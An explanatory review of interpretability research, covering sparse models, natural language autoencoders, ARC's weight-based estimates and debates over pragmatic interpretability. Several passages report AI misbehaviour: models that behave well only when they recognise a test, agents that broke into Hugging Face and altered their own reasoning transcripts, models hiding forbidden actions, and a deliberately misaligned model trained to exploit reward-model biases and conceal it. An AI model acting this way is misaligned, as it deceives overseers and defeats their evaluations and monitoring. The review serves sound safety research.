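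The main comparison in Gao and colleagues' paper covers models with 0.9 million to 14.8 million non-zero weights, while GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters. When the team removed more weights from a model of fixed total size, its circuits shrank but it predicted code less well. Training on more text improved prediction but generally made the circuits larger. Making the model wider with the same number of non-zero weights improved prediction and made the circuits smaller, but the team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Barez and colleagues reported the same limit a year later.

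Whether this is a good trade depends mostly on the size of the model. Suppose a researcher-day costs $1,000, in line with Shah's salary figure, and a circuit in a sparse model takes one day to interpret. If a circuit 16 times larger takes 16 times as long, the sparse model saves $15,000 of labour per circuit.

| Cost of training the dense model | Extra cost of a sparse one | Circuits needed to recover it |
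|---|---|---|
| $100 | $9,900 to $99,900 | 1 to 7 |
| $100 million | $9.9 billion to $99.9 billion | 660,000 to 6.7 million |

These figures exclude the cost of running the model, which would make the second row worse. Sparse training can easily be worth the cost for a small research model, but it is not feasible for a frontier model at present. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

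### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

If frontier models stay dense, sparse models are useful for safety only if researchers can use them to learn about dense ones. The two kinds may learn similar circuits, in which case researchers could learn what to look for in dense models by fully understanding a sparse model at the level of GPT-3. They could also train a sparse model as a stand-in for a particular dense one.

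The team trained "bridges" that translate activations between the two models before every attention and neuron layer. During training, they penalised translation errors. They also ran hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other, and penalised differences between the hybrids' predictions and the dense model's.

The researchers could then change one understandable channel in the sparse model and transfer the change to the dense model. When they switched the "quote type" channel from double to single, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

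These results suggest that the dense model represents the type of quote in a form the bridge can detect. They do not establish that the dense model uses anything like the nine connections, since it could compute the same property in another way. The models in these tests had only four layers. To limit the compute needed for a frontier model, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model on one narrow subject, such as deception. Someone would still have to choose examples in which the model uses the mechanism.

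### Simplifying a model that already exists

Several teams have since started from a finished dense model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a weight matrix *W* with two sparse ones,

*W* ≈ *AB*,

and treat each number passed from *A* to *B* as a unit for building circuits. They did this to all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 small, then adjusted the remaining weights. The result predicted text about as well as a model trained to be sparse from the start with the same number of non-zero weights (a loss of 3.44 against 3.45). It used 20.6 million tokens instead of 2.9 billion, not counting GPT-2's original training. Its circuits were about as small on two tasks, and on two others they held up where the sparse-trained model's circuits failed a test of necessity. Yan and colleagues also tried the method on a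 27-billion-parameter model, but only on one matrix. In GPT-2, errors from replacing every matrix had added up to a loss of 3.90 before the adjustment.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, thin out attention instead and leave the neurons dense. They continue training a model to use as few links between tokens as possible while keeping its loss below a set limit. A 7-billion-parameter model kept 0.44 percent of its links, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits in the thinned models had up to 100 times fewer connections, and it was easier to tell which heads carry a signal in an attribution graph.

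Focusing on one behaviour allows larger reductions. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) describes a method that removes the least important connections, trains a small add-on to reproduce the original outputs through the remaining ones, and undoes the cut if the model gets noticeably worse. Across four behaviours and eight models of up to 4 billion parameters, the circuits averaged 8.1 times smaller than those EAP-IG found in the unmodified models. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit had 24 heads, while a comparable circuit from the unmodified model had 61. Researchers had already documented the roles of 17 of the 24.

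The small circuit belongs to a modified model. Senthil Kumar found that in 10 of 11 cases it still predicted the original model's mistakes better than an equally small circuit taken from the original, so it retains some information about that model. But the training matches outputs, and the modified model could learn a new way to produce the same answer.

### Other designs

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) restricts activations instead, letting only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer be active at a time. Given descriptions of these neurons, a language model could distinguish text that activates them from text that does not with 87 percent accuracy, compared with 61 percent for a dense model with the same loss. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to reach that loss. Half of the extracted circuits had 12 neurons or fewer, but each explains a single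 prediction, whereas Gao and colleagues' circuits cover a whole task. The sparse and dense models had only five layers and were trained on children's stories.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that experts in mixture-of-experts models were easier to label when the model used a smaller share of them at once. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, go further and allow each expert to write to only one channel. Their model scored 0.52 on how specifically a description fits a channel, compared with 0.38 for a dense model and 0.27 for a standard mixture. It predicted text slightly better than the dense model, which used nearly the same computation per token, but clearly worse than the standard mixture.

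The largest model of this general kind is Steerling, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It includes a module meant to represent concepts that people understand. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that such a module only slightly changes how fast models improve with more computation. This approach needs far less extra computation than sparse weights, but understanding the concepts is not enough on its own to identify the algorithm that uses them.

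### Whether smaller circuits have fewer rivals

Drori tested whether pruning finds circuits that a sparse model really uses. In one nonsense task, the right answer after an opening such as "when Rita went home" was "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. The model had no reason to have learned this, yet pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The sensible version of the task, predicting "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes. Pruning can evidently create a behaviour the model never learned, as well as isolate one it did.

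Another test used sentences in which the correct pronoun, "him" or "her", refers to the first of two people. In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had different genders, so picking the opposite of the second person's gender worked equally well. Drori pruned the same model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 of the circuits met the target loss. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81 percent of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong because they picked the opposite of the second person's gender.

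Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. Drori also set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Using averages may give circuits that are more faithful but have more nodes. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their own circuits do not fully pass stricter tests, such as swapping any two values that supposedly mean the same thing.

Individual weights in sparse models are easier to explain than those in dense ones, though most remain unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model write a rule for when each weight matters. They then tested each rule on new text by switching the weight off wherever it was unnecessary according to the rule. Rules passed this test for 15 and 10 percent of the non-zero weights in two sparse models, and for 1.5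 and 0.4 percent in two dense ones.

Even a small circuit can have more than one interpretation. The XOR circuit with 24 consistent interpretations had only four hidden neurons. Simplifying a dense model can even add ambiguity. Yan and colleagues get different factors from the same matrix depending on whether they match its weights or its behaviour on sample text.

Small circuits make it possible to test every subset of their connections. A circuit with 13 connections has 8,192 subsets, which a computer can test one by one, while a circuit with 400 connections has about 10¹²⁰. Senthil Kumar ran this test on 19 condensed circuits and found that 11 contained no smaller circuit that worked. The test covers only subsets of the circuit, so a different circuit elsewhere in the network could still do the same job.

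## Settling for less than a complete human-readable algorithm

Gao and colleagues needed about a day to explain one small circuit, even in networks designed to be easy to read. Nobody can afford to train a frontier model with the same method. Two leading interpretability teams no longer aim mainly for a complete explanation of a network.

### Google DeepMind starts from the problem

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that Google DeepMind's team had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. The team now chooses a safety problem first, then a "proxy task", a smaller task with measurable results that would count as progress on the problem. They try simple methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and design new ones only if those fail. They accept that this work is broader than mechanistic interpretability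 and care little what people call it.

Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 percent because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Anthropic's researchers then weakened the concept "this is a test" by subtracting a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's activations towards or away from a concept. Sonnet then misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. The researchers did not need to know how the model recognises tests. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited this as a case where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

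Cost was only part of the reason for the change. The DeepMind team thought near-complete reverse engineering was still far out of reach, and Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field probably dead because of technical and practical barriers. But the team thought the strongest argument for the new approach was that it seemed more useful.

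They had also lost confidence in how they measured progress. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which they judged by how accurately a given number of features could reconstruct a model's activations. Perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but nobody could say how useful a modest reduction in error was. They learned far more from practical tests, including those on harmful requests, where the results were disappointing.

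### Anthropic's change a year later

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic. The interpretability team's main project had been to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially detecting misaligned thinking that a model does not write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also does basic research, at several levels of detail, on how models think and generalise.

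Lindsey gives urgency and usefulness as reasons to settle for less than a complete algorithm. Developers currently catch many problems by reading a model's written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and developers need to find out why.

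One such investigation followed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. The agents had altered small parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. Nobody seems to have examined the main model's activations, and by the time of the investigation even OpenAI's researchers could not run that model. Better tools might not have been enough, since the DeepMind team had warned that most existing techniques struggle with long tasks in complicated environments.

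### Turning an activation into text

The natural language autoencoder is one of the tools Anthropic has built for this kind of work. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with the activations at one layer of a model and one position in the text. A copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns this list of numbers into a few short paragraphs. A second copy, the reconstructor, has to recover the numbers from the paragraphs alone. If *h* is the original list and *ĥ* the reconstruction, training minimises

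error = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².

The researchers report the result as a score,

score = 1 − error / (average of ‖*h* − mean activation‖²),

which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the mean. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and each is a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.2) for the first and (0.2, 0.8) for the second, the error is 0.08 and the score is 0.84.

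The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by trial and error, writing several descriptions of the same activation and getting more reward for those that lead to better reconstructions.

The error formula does not reward readable text, so the two copies could invent a private code. In some early runs, the text became gibberish while the scores rose. The team therefore first trains both copies on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and penalises the verbaliser for drifting too far from its usual way of writing. Further training raises the score to between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowers the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

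For Gemma 3 27B, the main stage of training the autoencoder took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip hours. That is less than a sixth of the estimate for a cross-layer transcoder on the much smaller Gemma 2 9B, but the autoencoder covers only one layer and the figure excludes the training on summaries. The autoencoder is slow to use because each description is about 500 tokens long. Describing every position in a 10,000-token conversation requires generating 5 million tokens, and the team considers it impractical to do this for much longer conversations.

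Most of the saving is in human labour, because a person can read a description instead of labelling features and tracing a graph. A lighter tool, the Jacobian lens, uses one matrix per layer to read out concepts that a model represents there. Anthropic's October 2026 *Circuits Updates* introduced a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

### What the descriptions found

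An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and in one case even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message, as though the model were treating the user as a Russian speaker. Nobody would have thought to train a detector for this, but seeing it in the descriptions led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect the training data, where they found prompts translated into English and paired with answers still in the original language.

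They also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 knew it was being tested. They sampled 50 positions from each of its answers and flagged the answer if the description of any position mentioned a test. This flagged two ordinary coding conversations, or 4 percent, and both were about designing tests. The rate was above 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Checking more positions would flag more answers, so the percentages are useful only for comparison. On one evaluation, the method flagged fewer answers than a check of the model's written reasoning did, because the 50 positions often missed the relevant passage.

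The hardest test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases in reward models, which developers use to score answers. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide why it did so. An AI agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases.

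| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding natural language autoencoder | Effect of adding sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the cause | No reliable improvement |
| First stage only, which included the invented study | No benefit, because searching worked well | No reliable improvement |
| All stages | Agents found the cause more often | No reliable improvement |

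The first row is the most impressive, because a developer investigating an unfamiliar problem may not know which documents to search for. The autoencoder helped agents connect the odd behaviours to a common cause, but it didn't help them find significantly more of those behaviours. It also had to read the right layer, since versions trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. The team had changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which they thought the old rules undervalued. Two team members checked the new rules against 22 reports by hand, but an independent grader would have been better.

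### Why a description is not a mechanism

The descriptions contain many false statements. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source that the passage did not mention. The descriptions are more reliable on broad themes than on details, and claims that recur at several positions are also more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, so a better reconstruction score does not make the details trustworthy.

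Even a perfectly accurate description of the activations would leave out the algorithm that produced them. The toy network recognises "Nobel Peace" in two steps, while another network might have memorised the phrase as a unit. If both produce the same activations at the layer under study, the verbaliser will generate the same kind of description for both, because its input includes only those activations and not the steps that led to them.

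The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it can also add steps that are not in the activations. If they contained only "Dallas", it could infer "Texas" and include that in the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognise this danger, and say that the method cannot trace a statement in the description to a particular part of the activation.

Editing a description does allow a causal test. Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the description mentioned rabbits. The team replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations:

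change = reconstruction from edited text − reconstruction from original text.

After this steering, the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is evidence that the planned rhyme affects what the model writes, but it does not show how the model chose the rhyme or built a line around it.

In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 as the answer to a sum, and Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand. To find out how it settled on that answer, the team used an attribution graph, which showed the model attending more strongly to its own earlier answer than to the tool's. They suggest using descriptions to get ideas and slower methods to check them, so the descriptions reduce the number of mechanistic investigations but don't replace them.

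### Estimating behaviour from the weights

ARC still wants mechanistic explanations, but plans to use them in a way that doesn't require anyone to read them. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by an ARC researcher, describes the plan, which is to analyse a model's weights to estimate how often it would do something catastrophic, then train the model to lower that estimate.

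Developers can instead run a model on a large sample of inputs and count the failures. But if the model fails on one input in a billion, they need about 3 billion inputs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. A model that recognises tests might also behave well on all of them.

A single neuron is enough to illustrate how an estimate from the weights works. Suppose it has two independent inputs, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their weights are 3 and 4. The weighted sum then follows a bell curve with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The neuron outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so its average output is

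5/√(2π) ≈ 1.995.

Calculating this takes a few operations, while estimating it by sampling with a typical error of 0.01 takes about 85,000 runs. In a larger network, the outputs of one layer no longer follow independent bell curves, so ARC's method passes forward extra numbers that describe the shape of each distribution and how the neurons vary together. Keeping more of these numbers usually makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

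ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it never assumes that untested cases resemble tested ones. In one of its examples, the task is to estimate whether the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds 520 even and 480 odd, a surplus of 40. Treating those 1,000 as a representative sample gives an estimated surplus of 40/1,000, or 4 percent, among all the numbers. A mechanistic estimator starts from a reason to expect no surplus and corrects only for the numbers it has checked, which gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.000004 percent. If the starting assumption is wrong, the estimate can be very wrong, and someone has to supply the reason that the estimator lacked.

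ARC hopes that for every type of network and any level of precision, some estimator of this kind does at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation. It has an algorithm that beats sampling for multilayer perceptrons with normally distributed inputs. That result is an average over possible settings of the weights, but training produces very unusual settings. The estimator would therefore need "advice" about the structure that training has added.

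This advice might look nothing like an explanation for people. A short program containing the rules, the training method and a random seed can produce the weights of AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. That program fully describes where the weights came from, but running it means repeating the training. ARC currently guesses that useful advice would be a series of programs, each longer but quicker to run than the last.

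Finding structure in finished weights may be impossible in the worst case, since most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its outputs. ARC plans to avoid this problem by watching the structure form during training. The researcher says that this part of the plan consists of half-formed ideas, that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example, and that continued failure to find one would be a huge red flag. The earlier goal for a 432-parameter network involves the same difficulty. If humans don't need to understand the explanation, they no longer have to spend hours reading it, but a person or program still has to discover what training put into the weights.

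### The case that there is no short explanation

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think the whole search for a mechanistic explanation may be misguided. They compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte. An explanation that short would compress the model about a billionfold. They argue that if this were possible, it might also be possible to build a far smaller model that does the same job.

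Like Shah, they worry that a summary will leave out what matters for safety. Much of a network's complexity may come from handling unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and dangerous behaviour often appears in such cases.

They also cite the field's record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a decision, barely changed in one study when researchers replaced some of a network's layers with random values. A neuron in BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different collection of sentences. The Chinchilla study took months and produced only a partial explanation.

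The record is stronger evidence than the argument about compression, because a trained network can be much larger than the procedure it carries out. One four-layer network's exact program, for example, shrank from 16 million lines to three. An explanation can also be useful even if no one person can understand all of it at once, as Filan pointed out about laptops. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is stronger for tasks such as recognising a pedestrian, for which decades of work produced no short rule that performs as well as a network.

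They recommend working from the top down, by finding patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a concept such as honesty and then strengthening or weakening them. They point out that models often keep their general behaviour after losing whole layers, which suggests that individual parts matter less than their organisation. Anthropic's researchers steered Sonnet 4.5 in a similar way, and both methods have the advantage of not requiring a circuit.

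But changing a model from the top down can leave people unsure what they have changed. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite making models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge as one success of the approach. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined publicly released models that had supposedly unlearned facts useful for cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and they used individual neurons to help show how. Their study may not include the models Hendrycks and Hiscott had in mind, but it illustrates why a drop in test scores cannot settle whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge.

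### The case for continuing

Full reverse engineering still has plenty of supporters. *Reverse engineering*, part of an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time staff work on it and lists Olah, Gao, Sharkey and Geiger among those involved. Cammarata is more hopeful than he was, because he thinks most neurons are readable and AI agents can run the experiments.

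Shone and Dunlap provide some practical support for this. They used neurons to detect harmful text, choosing them by their descriptions and effects without training anything. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did. A developer with good labels would still use a classifier, but the neurons can be used before anyone has collected labels.

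A detailed mechanism can also predict failures that nobody has seen, as Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting circuit did for long nested lists. Describing the activations as "inside a nested list" would not have predicted those failures. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a related worry about their own method, that a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger even when mechanistic techniques can detect it.

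*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to how DeepMind chooses projects. Studying a network's internals takes more effort than asking the model questions, so if both are judged on the same practical task, the projects that score well will survive, whether or not they produce understanding. The DeepMind team would reply that researchers easily fool themselves without such a task, and the team's own year of work on sparse autoencoders is a fair example of this.

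A commenter on DeepMind's announcement thought this whole way of reasoning was a mistake, because nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work, least of all by considering only plans likely to produce results within ten years. Another replied that nearly all progress comes from small steps. The DeepMind team does not rule out the ambitious programme succeeding with enough time and investment, and still recommends some curiosity-driven research, with a time limit and a practical test at the end. Such a limit would probably have stopped the work on InceptionV1 long before Cammarata returned to it six years after *Zoom In*.
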